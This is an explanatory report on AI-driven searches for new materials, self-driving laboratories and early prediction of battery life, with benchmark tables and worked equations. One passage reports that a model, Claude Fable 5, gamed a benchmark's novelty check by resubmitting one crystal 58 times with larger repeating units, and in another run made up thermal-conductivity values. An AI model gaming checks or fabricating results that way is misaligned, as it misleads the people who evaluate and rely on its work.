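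Recipes for making new materials are the least certain part. MIT (2026) announced a model that suggests ways to make theoretical materials, but good tests of such tools are scarce. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) finds that only a few synthesis techniques have their own tests, and most of those tests are narrow. Scores may also be too high, because a model's training data may include the published recipes. To avoid this problem, *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) presents a test based on the measured outcomes of 240 syntheses instead of published recipes.

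### What the best-known searches found

GNoME, from Google DeepMind, produced the longest list. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained a neural network to predict the energies of crystals, checked its most promising candidates with DFT, and added the results to its training data. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT found to be stable rose from less than 6 per cent to more than 80 per cent. The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with previously known materials. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the updated hull, compared with about 48,000 crystals known before. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 promising lithium conductors.

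Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are sound, although those chemists found the compounds without GNoME. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) chose ten entries from GNoME's list at random and matched every one to a known structure type. They also counted more than 41,000 entries, about 11 per cent of the list, that contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium. They thought the methods were promising but found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

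The Microsoft and PNNL team tested its predictions by trying to make four compounds: three from the final 23 and a predicted new form of a known one. Three attempts yielded the same well-known compound, Li₃YCl₆. The fourth produced Na₂LiYCl₆, which matched its predicted structure but conducted poorly. The team had predicted a conductivity of 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm) at room temperature but measured 0.0022 mS/cm at 100 °C. The predicted value was more than 50 times the measured one, even though ions move more easily at the higher temperature. A practical solid electrolyte needs roughly 1 mS/cm at room temperature.

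*Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) points out that the team used experiments only at the end, to confirm its predictions. Feeding failures like these three back into the model would improve the next search.

Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidate materials for each of four target values of bulk modulus. Filters cut the total to 75, experts chose four, and the laboratory made one, a tantalum chromium oxide. The target bulk modulus for this material was 200 GPa. The best of four measurements gave 169 GPa, within 20 per cent of the target, and the average was 158 GPa.

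The compound was not new, however. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the X-ray data and identified it as a slight variant of an oxide that chemists first reported in 1971. That oxide was already in MatterGen's reference data, and its bulk modulus is 181 GPa, higher than the supposed discovery's. This is only one compound, and MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 experimentally verified structures that were missing from its training data. It can evidently propose crystals that exist, but it is still unclear whether it can find better ones than chemists already have.

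### Results from 2026

The searches of 2026 were large, but most of their results are still predictions. In July, an agent named ElementsClaw finished screening 2.4 million crystal structures and predicted 68,000 superconductors (Zhan, 2026, *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗*, a newspaper article on whether AI will replace materials scientists). A search for antiferromagnets, materials whose atomic magnets cancel out, was much more selective. It generated 110,000 structures, kept 80 candidates and confirmed four as stable, all by calculation (Osama, 2026, *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics*).

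*Material Discovery Bench*, from Discovered Materials, is the clearest measurement of how well frontier language models do this work. Models must find an electrical insulator that conducts heat well, so that chipmakers can stack memory on processors without overheating them. Each model works on its own for 30 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. To count, a material must be new, hold together when its atoms vibrate, and meet set limits for heat conduction, electrical behaviour and stiffness. The model must also submit a recipe for making a thin film of the material. Another language model grades the recipes against criteria written by thin-film experts, who also checked the grading.

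| Model | Computed materials per run | Recipes graded | Recipes a reviewer would not attempt | Plausible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 81% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 222 | 96% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 160 | 88% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | – | 0 |

All seven models, working without human help, found materials that met the computed limits. Of more than 500 materials, only one came with a plausible recipe, and Discovered Materials is still trying to make it. Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable way to form the intended crystal, so chemists would have to work out nearly all the recipes themselves. Newer models may do better, and a poor recipe doesn't prove that nobody could make the material.

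Some models also cheated. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating units, and the novelty check did not detect that the crystal was the same. In another run, it made up the thermal conductivity for 15 submissions in a row.

### Why promising candidates fail

Fable 5's trick and MatterGen's false discovery involved a similar weakness in software that compares crystal descriptions. The same crystal has many valid descriptions, with larger or smaller repeating units and different starting points, so the software can mistake a known compound for a new one. Juelsholt concludes that an expert has to inspect every supposedly new compound, which takes away much of the speed of searching by computer.

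Disorder makes the problem worse. In many real crystals, two similar metals occupy the same kind of site at random. DFT searches usually calculate energies at absolute zero for small, perfectly ordered crystals, so they assign each metal its own position and predict a new ordered compound. At furnace temperatures, random mixing lowers the free energy, which determines which form is stable. For two metals in equal amounts, the reduction is kT ln 2 per metal atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin this is about 60 meV, often enough to outweigh the small energy advantage of ordering. Cheetham and Seshadri found improbable ordering throughout GNoME's list, and say critics had raised the same issue about an automated laboratory's output.

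Ignoring disorder also means missing good battery materials. Chen and colleagues note that fast lithium conductors commonly have disordered sites and defects, which their search left out. Their voltage filter was so strict that it would have rejected most known solid electrolytes, including some of the best.

Other candidates are stable according to calculations but very hard to make, because the ingredients react to form something else first. Schlesinger and colleagues compare two oxides, LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃, both about 30 meV above the hull. Lanthanum and niobium oxides have a much stronger tendency to form a competing compound, LaNbO₄, so LaNb₃O₉ is harder to make pure. The team scored possible recipes by how strongly the ingredients favour the target over its competitors, then examined 2,673 oxides from a generative model. Only 40 per cent were within 100 meV of the hull, and only 16 per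 cent also had a recipe that scored within the range of most successful syntheses.

AI models that predict directly whether a material can be made gave far higher estimates. Three of the four that Schlesinger and colleagues tested predicted that between 50 and 77 per cent of the same oxides could be made. One reason is that chemists rarely publish failed attempts, so the models are trained on few examples of what doesn't work.

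A material can also reach its target and still be useless. MatterGen's incompressible crystals may not be hard, since hardness also requires resistance to shear, and its magnet candidates must meet other requirements besides strong magnetisation. Each extra requirement removes most of the remaining candidates. In the Microsoft search, about one in 26,000 stable crystals met every requirement, and the requirements did not include cycle life in a real cell.

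### Whether the searches have sped up research

In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a working paper on how AI affects the output of materials scientists, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. An MIT doctoral student in economics had released it in November 2024, and prominent economists had praised it. The paper reported that, among 1,018 scientists at a large American company, those with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations. Forecasts should not use these figures or estimates that rely on them.

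The remaining evidence is mostly expert opinion, and the experts disagree. Zhan quotes a Northwestern University professor who thinks an alloy that once took 20 years to develop might now take between six months and three years. Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics, told a forum in 2026 that he had seen no major breakthrough from five or six years of intense AI work on materials. The two may be describing different tasks. Adjusting the recipe of a familiar alloy avoids many of the problems of working with an unknown crystal, and may be more useful for a robot's frame or gears.

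The longer record is a reason for caution. In 2011 the United States launched the Materials Genome Initiative, which aimed to use computing and data to at least halve the 10 to 20 years a material usually takes to get from laboratory to use. Zhang Zengzhi, secretary-general of the Chinese Materials Research Society, told Zhan that the world had still not generally achieved this reduction. Computing was only part of the delay. A laboratory making one compound a day would need about a thousand years to make all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals.

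## Making and testing candidates in self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next candidate, so the laboratory doesn't have to make them all. Robots mix, heat and measure the samples, often through the night. Such a laboratory can now screen a couple of hundred liquid electrolytes in a day. Powders, which go into electrodes and solid electrolytes, take much longer, and finding out how long a cell will last takes more than a day even with robots.

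### One turn of the loop

Clio, a robot built at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early self-driving laboratory for lithium-ion electrolytes. Dave, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes*, used it to search for the mixture of three common solvents and one lithium salt that carries ions most easily. Each turn of the loop had four steps:

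1. Mix: pumps draw measured amounts from bottles of ready-made solution into a small vessel, where ultrasound stirs them.
2. Measure: the liquid flows past two platinum wires, and an instrument works out its conductivity from the resistance between them. Clio does this three times and discards the first result, which traces of the previous rinse can distort.
3. Update: the software adds the result to a statistical model that predicts the conductivity of every mixture Clio has not yet tried.
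4. Choose: the software uses these predictions to pick the next mixture, and Clio rinses its tubes and starts again.

### How the software chooses

Clio's software uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best of many options when each test is expensive. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) explains the standard version, which uses a Gaussian process as its statistical model. For each untested mixture, this model gives a predicted value, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.

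The model assumes that similar mixtures give similar results. In one common form, the correlation between two mixtures a distance d apart is

ρ = exp(−d² / 2l²)

The length scale, l, is roughly how far a recipe can change before its result changes much. The software usually estimates it from the data.

Suppose the model starts by predicting 10 mS/cm for every mixture, with a standard deviation of 2, and the first test gives 12. Ignoring measurement error, the prediction for any other mixture becomes 10 + ρ × (12 − 10), and its standard deviation becomes 2 × √(1 − ρ²). Mixture A is a tenth of a length scale from the tested mixture, so its prediction is 12.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Mixture B is one length scale away, so its prediction is 11.2 with a standard deviation of 1.6.

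Testing A would exploit what the model already predicts well, while testing B would explore. A common way to decide is to calculate the expected improvement, the average amount by which a mixture would beat the best result so far, b, counting any worse result as zero:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For A, z is 0 and the expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.399, or 0.08 mS/cm. For B, z is −0.5 and the expected improvement is −0.8 × 0.309 + 1.6 × 0.352, or 0.32 mS/cm. The software therefore tests B. A is more likely to beat 12 (about 50 per cent against 31), but any gain would be small. If later tests reduced B's standard deviation to 0.3 without changing its prediction, B's expected improvement would drop below 0.001, and A would be the better choice.

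### Fast tests of liquids

Clio tested 42 of more than 1,000 possible mixtures in two working days and found one with a conductivity of 13.7 mS/cm. Dave and colleagues then tried six of Clio's mixtures in small graphite cells, which a person had to fill by hand, and compared them with a standard electrolyte. After a charge at a nominal 15-minute rate, the best cell with a Clio mixture delivered 13 per cent more charge than the best standard cell.

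High conductivity helps a cell charge quickly, but it does not show how fast the electrolyte reacts with the electrodes and ages the cell. Some cells in this test failed before completing five more fast charges.

Newer machines measure conductivity much faster. In *BRINE*, Ramezani, Nandi and colleagues (2025) tested about 230 mixtures in under 20 hours, or one every five minutes, with a low-cost robot that also used Bayesian optimisation. These recipes are of no direct use to a robot maker, because conductivity was the only target and the salts were dissolved in water, which breaks down at the voltages of ordinary lithium-ion cells.

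Chemical stability takes longer to measure than conductivity, though robots can test many samples at once. Argonne National Laboratory's *Autonomous discovery-driven Argonne study inspires paradigm shift in battery research* describes more than 6,000 experiments in five months on chemicals for organic flow batteries. These batteries store energy in tanks of liquid and would suit power grids, not robots. A robot filled plates of 384 tiny wells with mixtures of charged molecules and solvents. Optical instruments tracked the colour of each well, which changed as the molecules decayed. The team used machine learning to pick which solvents to test, so it could characterise 540 solvents by sampling only a third of them.

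Only three solvents clearly outperformed the baseline. Most of the others broke down in similar ways, which suggests a basic limit on how stable these molecules can be. The laboratory produced this mostly negative result in months, and the finding may save other chemists years of looking for a solvent that doesn't exist.

### Tests in working cells

Some laboratories now build and test whole cells automatically. *Accelerating aqueous electrolyte design with automated full-cell battery experimentation and Bayesian optimization* (Yik, Hvarfner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a robot assembles coin cells, which are button-sized test cells, and software chooses each new electrolyte based on how earlier ones performed. The system searched mixtures of water, four organic solvents and two lithium salts. Cells with an optimised mixture returned at least 94 per cent of the charge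 put into them, but batteries that power robots need to return a far higher share. If the missing 6 per cent were all permanently lost lithium, a cell would lose half its capacity in about 11 cycles. Some of the charge probably went into making hydrogen from the water instead, a reaction that the chosen solvents helped to suppress.

Assembling the cells takes very little of the total time. *ALBATROSS* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot from the South Korean university KAIST and LG Energy Solution that mixes an electrolyte, builds a coin cell and starts testing it in about four minutes. The robot successfully assembled 85 of 87 cells. Their capacities varied by about 1.3 per cent, close to the variation in cells an experienced researcher made by hand.

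The ALBATROSS robot builds 48 cells in about 200 minutes, but testing them takes about six days, so assembly accounts for 2 per cent of the time. At its full rate of 240 cells a month, the robot spends 16 hours on assembly. More test channels would not shorten the six days, which cover little more than 50 cycles. Lee and colleagues therefore want software that can predict long-term life from short tests. They checked the robot's consistency with a single recipe and left the automatic choice of electrolytes to future work.

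Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer*, made cycle life itself the target. They considered 720 electrolyte recipes for lithium-metal cells and tested them in coin cells with lithium on both sides. Similar recipes often had very different cycle lives, because changing one ingredient could have a large effect, and a standard Gaussian process predicted them poorly. The team therefore fed the Gaussian process the output of a neural network, which learned to place recipes with similar cycle lives close together, even if their ingredients differed.

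They had 32 test channels to fill in each round. The software chose each recipe by randomly drawing one plausible set of lifetimes from the model and taking the recipe with the longest life in that set. Repeating the draw produced a mix of safe and risky choices. Average life rose from 42 cycles in the first round, when recipes were chosen at random, to 61, 88 and 125 in the next three, with 128 cells tested in all.

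Each cycle took eight hours, so a cell that lasted 125 cycles occupied its channel for six weeks. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report that the five best recipes lasted about 200 to 235 cycles, or nine to eleven weeks, compared with 60 to 185 cycles for three recipes from earlier research. Testing cells to failure therefore takes longer as the electrolytes improve, and software that chooses recipes faster doesn't shorten the tests.

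However, the team could use its results from the first 720 recipes to calculate how long cells with each combination of ingredients lasted on average, then use these averages to rank 5,400 more complex recipes without further tests. Cells made from four of the top five recipes lasted about 200 cycles on average, and those from the fifth failed early.

Recipes that lasted in cells with lithium on both sides did not necessarily last in complete cells. When Hong and colleagues paired lithium with a nickel-rich oxide, the software's first eight recommended recipes kept an average of only 58 per cent of their capacity after 100 cycles. The software then learned from these results, and its next five recipes kept 84 per cent. After the team added a newly reported solvent and additive to the search, one recipe kept 83 per cent over 250 cycles.

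Even these complete coin cells were far from the light cells a robot needs. Each stored only about 1.6 mAh but contained 50 microlitres of electrolyte, which would limit its specific energy to roughly 100 Wh/kg even if its other parts weighed nothing. The earlier cells had an even larger excess of lithium, with each lithium disc holding about 60 times as much as moved in one cycle. A 400 Wh/kg cell has little lithium or electrolyte to spare, and Frith and colleagues warned that a recipe that lasts in a cell with a large excess may fail quickly in a realistic one.

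### Powders and electrodes

Pumps can measure out liquids precisely, and a rinse cleans the equipment within minutes. But solid electrolytes start as powders, which a robot has to weigh, mix and bake in a furnace. It then has to identify the crystals that formed, usually by X-ray diffraction, since each crystal structure scatters X-rays in its own pattern of peaks. Measuring conductivity takes more work, because the powder must first be pressed and then baked again to form a dense pellet.

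An electrode needs several more steps. Workers or machines mix the powder with a binder and a liquid, spread the paste on metal foil, then dry and press it. An uneven coating can make a good material perform badly in tests. The electrolyte laboratories avoided this work by buying electrodes. Clio's mixtures went into cells that already contained electrodes. Lee and colleagues bought ready-coated electrodes, as did Hong and colleagues. A laboratory testing a new electrode material can't buy it ready-coated.

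When experiments are this slow, chemical knowledge can make many of them unnecessary. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe an effort to grow thin films of lanthanum aluminium oxide, which contains equal numbers of lanthanum and aluminium atoms. Software that favoured recipes near this ratio needed 15 growth runs to get a good film, compared with 43 for software that didn't. Failed runs are useful too, but only if the software records them as poor results, because if it discards them it may keep proposing similar recipes.

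The A-Lab, an automated laboratory for powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, combines both ideas. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to search for solid electrolytes that conduct sodium. The software first scored compositions by their predicted stability and their resemblance to known good conductors. If a sample contained unwanted crystals, the software steered away from compositions rich in those crystals' elements. In one early test, the intended crystal made up only 53 per cent of the sample by weight. The software reduced the germanium content, among other changes, and the next sample was pure.

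In the main search, 23 of 78 trials produced mainly the intended type of crystal, and 18 of those had compositions in or near the range that the team expected to conduct well. Each furnace holds eight samples, so the team picked 16 compositions for the second round to fill every load.

Rendy and colleagues measured the conductivity of only six samples. Three had compositions in or near the favoured range, and they reached 0.7, 0.3 and 0.01 mS/cm. The best is close to the 1 mS/cm that a practical solid electrolyte needs. Ions move more than five times as easily inside its grains as through the whole pellet, so better pressing and baking might raise its conductivity. Because sodium cells usually store less energy per kilogram than lithium ones, the result matters more to robotics as a test of the method than as a new material.

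### The dispute over the A-Lab

The A-Lab's first major result shows how errors in analysis can undermine a fast laboratory. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days, without human help. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Sisson (2026) writes in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the paper was later corrected, which Chemical & Engineering News reported in January 2026.

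One objection was that the analysis ignored disorder, the same problem that Cheetham and Seshadri found in GNoME's list. A known, disordered compound can give almost the same X-ray pattern as the new, ordered one that the laboratory is trying to make. The software may then find a good match and count the sample as a success, even though the laboratory has only remade a known material.

The A-Lab's sodium search had stricter checks. Rendy and colleagues counted a sample as a failure if the dimensions of its crystal lattice differed too much from those predicted. They also used an electron microscope to check the composition of the six samples whose conductivity they measured. The automated X-ray analysis still sometimes missed minor impurities. Checking every sample as thoroughly as those six would take up much of the time the robots save.

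### What the claimed speed-ups compare

A self-driving laboratory can save time by needing fewer experiments, completing more per hour, or running more hours a week. Published speedup factors often cover only one of these, and their baselines differ. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed many studies and found that the software needed a median of six times fewer experiments than a reference strategy to reach a given result. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables.

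| Source of the claim | Claimed saving | Baseline | Where the saving comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | 6 times | random search by the same robot, in simulation | fewer experiments |
| Adesiji and colleagues | 6 times (median) | a reference strategy | fewer experiments |
| Hong and colleagues | about 23 times | five cells for each of 720 recipes | fewer experiments |
| Argonne National Laboratory | 12 to 19 times | its own estimate of five to eight years by traditional methods | more experiments per hour, perhaps longer hours |
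| A-Lab | about 100 times | a human researcher, task unspecified | not separated |

Clio's sixfold saving in experiments applies only to getting within about 1.5 per cent of the highest possible conductivity. Good mixtures were so common that random search did about as well as the software up to 95 per cent of the maximum. After 40 simulated experiments, the software's best mixture was only about 2.5 per cent better than the best from random search, though the gain could be larger in a harder search.

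There is good evidence that the software saves experiments. *RECOB* (Xie, Wan and Chen, 2026) compared ten search methods on 14 tasks built from real laboratory data, including data from Clio and BRINE. Methods that learn a model generally beat those that don't use earlier results. But competent chemists don't pick mixtures at random, so a comparison with people is more useful. Wakabayashi and Otsuka cite a test on a chemical reaction in which Bayesian optimisation was more consistent than expert chemists and engineers and needed fewer experiments on average.

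Hong and colleagues' saving has an even weaker baseline, because hardly anyone would test five cells of every recipe. Argonne's speedup is five to eight years divided by five months. It is a plausible measure of how much robots and well plates speed up quick tests of liquids, but the five to eight years is an estimate.

Longer hours can speed up the work by at most about 4.2 times, because a machine that never stops runs 168 hours a week, compared with a 40-hour working week. The gain is smaller for baking and battery cycling, since furnaces and test equipment in ordinary laboratories already run overnight.

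Sisson reports that the A-Lab "iterates" at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Loading a furnace by robot doesn't make a sample bake faster, so most of the factor must come from handling more samples at once and from shorter gaps between steps. For example, a laboratory that ran all week and baked 24 samples at a time would process about 100 times as many as a researcher who worked 40 hours and baked one at a time. If the researcher also baked eight at a time, the factor would fall to about 13. Both factors compare the number of samples processed, not the number that were new materials, which was the subject of the 2023 dispute.

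*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that such factors can rise even while a laboratory produces fewer confirmed findings for the resources it uses. This can happen if the laboratory adds parallel instruments, switches to easier tests, or leaves set-up time and human work out of the calculation. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container can stop the work at night. When the robots can't recover by themselves, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed, using the laboratory's cameras.

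People also have to program each new kind of experiment. At the University of Michigan's automated battery laboratory, researchers used to write a separate script for each device, which took considerable expertise. In *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced these scripts with short descriptions of the experiment, which software checks for safety and translates into commands for the instruments. AI agents could write these descriptions, which might remove much of the set-up time. The checks are important because instruments drift out of calibration and robots can't undo some mistakes, such as wasting a chemical or contaminating a sample.

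## Testing whether a part will last

A lithium-ion cell that charges in an hour and discharges in an hour needs 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, to complete 1,000 cycles. Testing more cells in parallel doesn't shorten this time. Cars and robots both need roughly this many cycles. Lechner, Kollenda and colleagues calculate in *Cost modeling for the GWh-scale production of modern lithium-ion battery cells* (2024) that a car with a range of 200 km would travel 200,000 km in 1,000 cycles. A robot that empties its pack twice per working day would reach 1,000 cycles in two years.

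Testers can save some time by charging and discharging cells faster. *Long-horizon Forecasting of Sodium-ion Battery Charge-profile Evolution and Degradation* (Zhang, Magaud and colleagues, 2026) used data from two sodium-ion cells that each completed about 2,200 cycles in 75 days, or one every 49 minutes. The cells were charged at a rate that would nominally fill them in half an hour and discharged at one that would empty them in 12 minutes. A walking robot drains its pack over several hours, so a test this harsh may wear out a cell in a way that ordinary use would not.

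### Ageing in use and ageing on the shelf

Faster cycling does not shorten a test of calendar life, because the film on the negative electrode keeps growing while a cell sits unused. The film grows faster when the cell is warm or highly charged. Charging a cell quickly, in the cold, or when it is nearly full can cause a different kind of damage, in which lithium plates out as metal on the surface of the graphite. At some point the cell may start to fail rapidly, even under moderate use.

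Because the two kinds of ageing depend on different conditions, a thorough test has to cover many combinations. For *Comprehensive battery aging dataset*, Luh and Blank (2024) aged 228 cells of a single commercial model under 76 sets of conditions, with three cells for each. They stored some cells, cycled others and put the rest through simulated car journeys, at temperatures from 0 to 40 °C. They collected the published data in 449 days by testing all the sets in parallel, which would have taken 93 years one set at a time.

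Software can reduce the number of combinations to test. *Machine Learning Breakthrough Transforms Battery Lifespan Prediction* (Vu, 2025) describes a model from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that picks the ageing tests whose results it can predict least well, much as a self-driving laboratory picks recipes. The study covered only one temperature at a time, according to Berkeley Lab.

### Speeding up ageing with heat

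Most chemical reactions run faster when they are warmer, so testers heat cells to make them age sooner. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate of a reaction at an absolute temperature T:

rate = A × exp(−E / RT)

E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must get over to react. R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and A is a constant for the reaction. Dividing the rate at the test temperature, T₂, by the rate in normal use, T₁, removes A:

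speed-up = exp[(E / R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

If a cell's ageing has an activation energy of 50 kJ/mol, heating the cell from 25 to 55 °C makes it age 6.3 times as fast. A storage test at 55 °C can then reproduce ten years of ageing at 25 °C in about 19 months.

The result depends heavily on E. The same 19 months would represent only about seven years if E were 40 kJ/mol, and more than 14 if it were 60 kJ/mol. Testers therefore have to measure the speed-up at several temperatures, which also takes time. Assuming a speed-up instead is risky, as a medical example shows. *Stability Study of Synthetic Diamond Using a Thermally Controlled Biological Environment*, a paper on electrodes for implants, compares measurements with the common rule of thumb that reactions double in speed with every 10 °C. The rule gave a 19-fold speed-up, but the measured speed-up was 12.9-fold.

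The equation also describes only one reaction at a time. Suppose a second reaction, with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol, runs at 5 per cent of the speed of the first at 25 °C. Heating the cell to 55 °C makes the second reaction 40 times faster, so it does about a quarter of the damage. The cell then fails early in the oven because of a reaction that would hardly have mattered in a robot, and the developer may reject a good recipe.

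More dangerously, a heated test can pass a cell that will fail on a winter patrol, because lithium plating gets worse in the cold. The result also depends on how quickly the tester drains the aged cell. *Calendar Aging Triggers Critical Performance Degradation of Lithium Primary Batteries* reports on non-rechargeable lithium cells stored for up to ten years. When drained slowly, the cells were found to have lost about 1.2 per cent of their charge a year, in line with the Arrhenius equation. When drained in pulses at a much higher current, the ten-year-old cells delivered only 66.3 per cent of their capacity. Rechargeable cells may behave differently, but a robot needs high current when it lifts a load or catches itself from a fall, and a slow-drain test would not reveal this kind of loss.

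Temperature also varies inside a robot. *An integrated method for state of charge estimation, lifetime prediction* applies the Arrhenius equation to the capacity a cell loses with each cycle, but leaves out temperature differences within the cell. At the example's activation energy of 50 kJ/mol, a cell that is 10 °C warmer than its neighbours in a crowded torso ages almost twice as fast, and one weak cell can limit the whole pack.

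### Predicting life from the first cycles

The other way to shorten a test is to stop it early and predict the rest. *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that used the first 100 cycles to predict cycle life with an error of 9.1 per cent, or 91 cycles for a cell that lasts 1,000. Capacity had not begun to fall by then, and the median cell had gained 0.2 per cent. The model could still make predictions because the discharge curve changed shape slightly between early cycles in cells that later proved to have short lives. All 124 cells in the data set were of one commercial iron-phosphate type, according to *Foundation Models Knowledge Distillation For Battery Capacity Degradation Forecast* (2025).

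A year later, in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia and colleagues used such a predictor in an automated search of 224 charging schedules for the one that wore cells out least. The search took 16 days, and they estimated that testing every schedule until the cells wore out would have taken more than 500 days.

Battery lifetime is harder to predict when cells are used under varied conditions. *Predicting Battery Lifetime Under Varying Usage Conditions from Early Aging Data* (2023) used data from 225 cells with nickel-manganese-cobalt electrodes, aged under a wide range of conditions. Its model used the first 5 per cent of the ageing data to predict the cells' lifetimes with an error of 22 per cent.

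The most impressive recent result comes from cells that a manufacturer had built for development. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, predicted the cycle life of 123 large pouch cells from the battery maker Farasis, which also funded the work. The cells were of eight types, some with silicon in the negative electrode, and formed 37 groups by type and test conditions. The method, Discovery Learning, works in four steps:

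1. Software picks the groups that would tell it most, and testers run those cells for the equivalent of 50 full cycles.
2. A physical model of a cell estimates what is happening inside, such as how fast lithium diffuses through each electrode and how much the surface film resists it.
3. A second model, trained only on public data from small cylindrical cells, turns these estimates into a predicted cycle life.
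4. A third model learns from these predictions and estimates the life of the remaining groups from their temperature and current alone.

The average error was 7.2 per cent. The groups with no test data had almost the same percentage error as the others, but their typical error in cycles was more than twice as large. The team counted a cell as worn out at 90 per cent of its original capacity, not the usual 80. Most of these cells faded slowly at first and then faster, so stopping at 90 per cent leaves out some of the period that is hardest to predict.

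University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days' data* (2026) reports that Discovery Learning takes 2 per cent of the time conventional testing does. This figure assumes equipment that can hold only eight cells. Conventional testing of the 123 cells would then take 16 rounds of 83 days, or 1,333 days, while Discovery Learning would take eight rounds of about four days, or 33 days. A company with a channel for every cell could finish the full conventional test in 83 days. Discovery Learning would still need two rounds, because its last choice of cells depended on predictions for the earlier ones, so it would take a little over eight days, about a tenth of the time.

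A developer will also want to test the final design in full. Suppose a cell goes through five designs, each based on the results of the last. Testing all five in full takes 417 days. If early prediction replaces the first four full tests and takes about four days per design, the total is 100 days, including the final full test. Testing is then about four times as fast, not counting the time to build each batch of cells.

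### When the chemistry is new

Lifetime predictions are weakest for new materials, which are what AI-driven searches aim to find. The clearest evidence comes from *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), which trained a model for many kinds of cell on 13 sets of lithium-ion data. The model predicted the lives of other cells from those sets with an error of 15.1 per cent, and further training for each set reduced the error to 13.7 per cent. Without further training, it made large errors on sodium-ion cells, zinc-ion cells and large industrial lithium-ion cells.

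In *HypoLoop*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) report that a model's predictions of how long sodium-ion cells would last were wrong by an average of 601 per cent. A prediction can't be more than 100 per cent too low, so nearly all of this error must come from overestimates. On average, the model predicted about seven times the true life. A developer who relied on it would have kept cells that were about to fail.

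| Test of a prediction model | Data from each new cell | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Severson and colleagues, one cell type | first 100 cycles | 9.1% |
| Varied use, nickel-manganese-cobalt cells | first 5% of ageing data | 22% |
| Discovery Learning, eight new lithium-ion types | first 50 cycles, about half the cells | 7.2% |
| Pretrained transformer, familiar lithium-ion data sets | up to 100 cycles | 15.1% |
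| Pretrained transformer, sodium-ion, no correction | up to 100 cycles | 601% |
| The same, after learning from measured sodium-ion cells | up to 100 cycles | 19 to 48% |

The last row is more encouraging. When Li and colleagues rescaled the predictions to fit measured sodium-ion cells, the error fell to 35 per cent, and the best adjustment of the model itself reduced it to 19 per cent. But this requires first running those cells to the end of their lives. In the example with five designs, fully testing the first design as well as the last would raise the total to 179 days and make testing only 2.3 times as fast as without prediction.

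Discovery Learning did well on cells that were missing from its training data, but these were all lithium-ion cells. Its physical model describes lithium moving in and out of particles in both electrodes, and a lithium-metal electrode has no such particles. Lithium-metal cells also tend to fail suddenly, when their spare lithium runs out. The voltage curve may give earlier warning, as it did for Severson and colleagues, but a developer would have to confirm this for each new design.

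Public data are too limited to settle the matter. *Large Models for Battery Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) says the most comprehensive collection covers 990 batteries across 59 chemical systems, an average of about 17 batteries per system. Even two cells of the same type can differ. When Zhang, Magaud and colleagues trained a model on one of their two sodium-ion cells and applied it to the other, its estimates of remaining capacity were off by an average of 12.85 percentage points, more than half of the 20 points a cell usually loses over its life. Retraining on new measurements every 200 cycles reduced the error to 3.8 points, but that requires the test to keep running. Battery makers hold far more data than they publish, so large manufacturers will probably be the first to get reliable predictions for new chemistries.

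### Frames, bearings and gears

Metal parts fail through repeated loading. Engineers describe this with a fatigue curve, which plots the stress on a sample against the number of cycles it survives. Small increases in stress can greatly shorten a part's life. If life falls with the eighth power of stress, for example, 10 per cent more stress cuts it by more than half. Many steels have a level of stress below which they last almost indefinitely, while aluminium has no clear limit. A lighter frame usually works at higher stress, so designers need a fatigue curve for a new alloy before they can safely remove weight.

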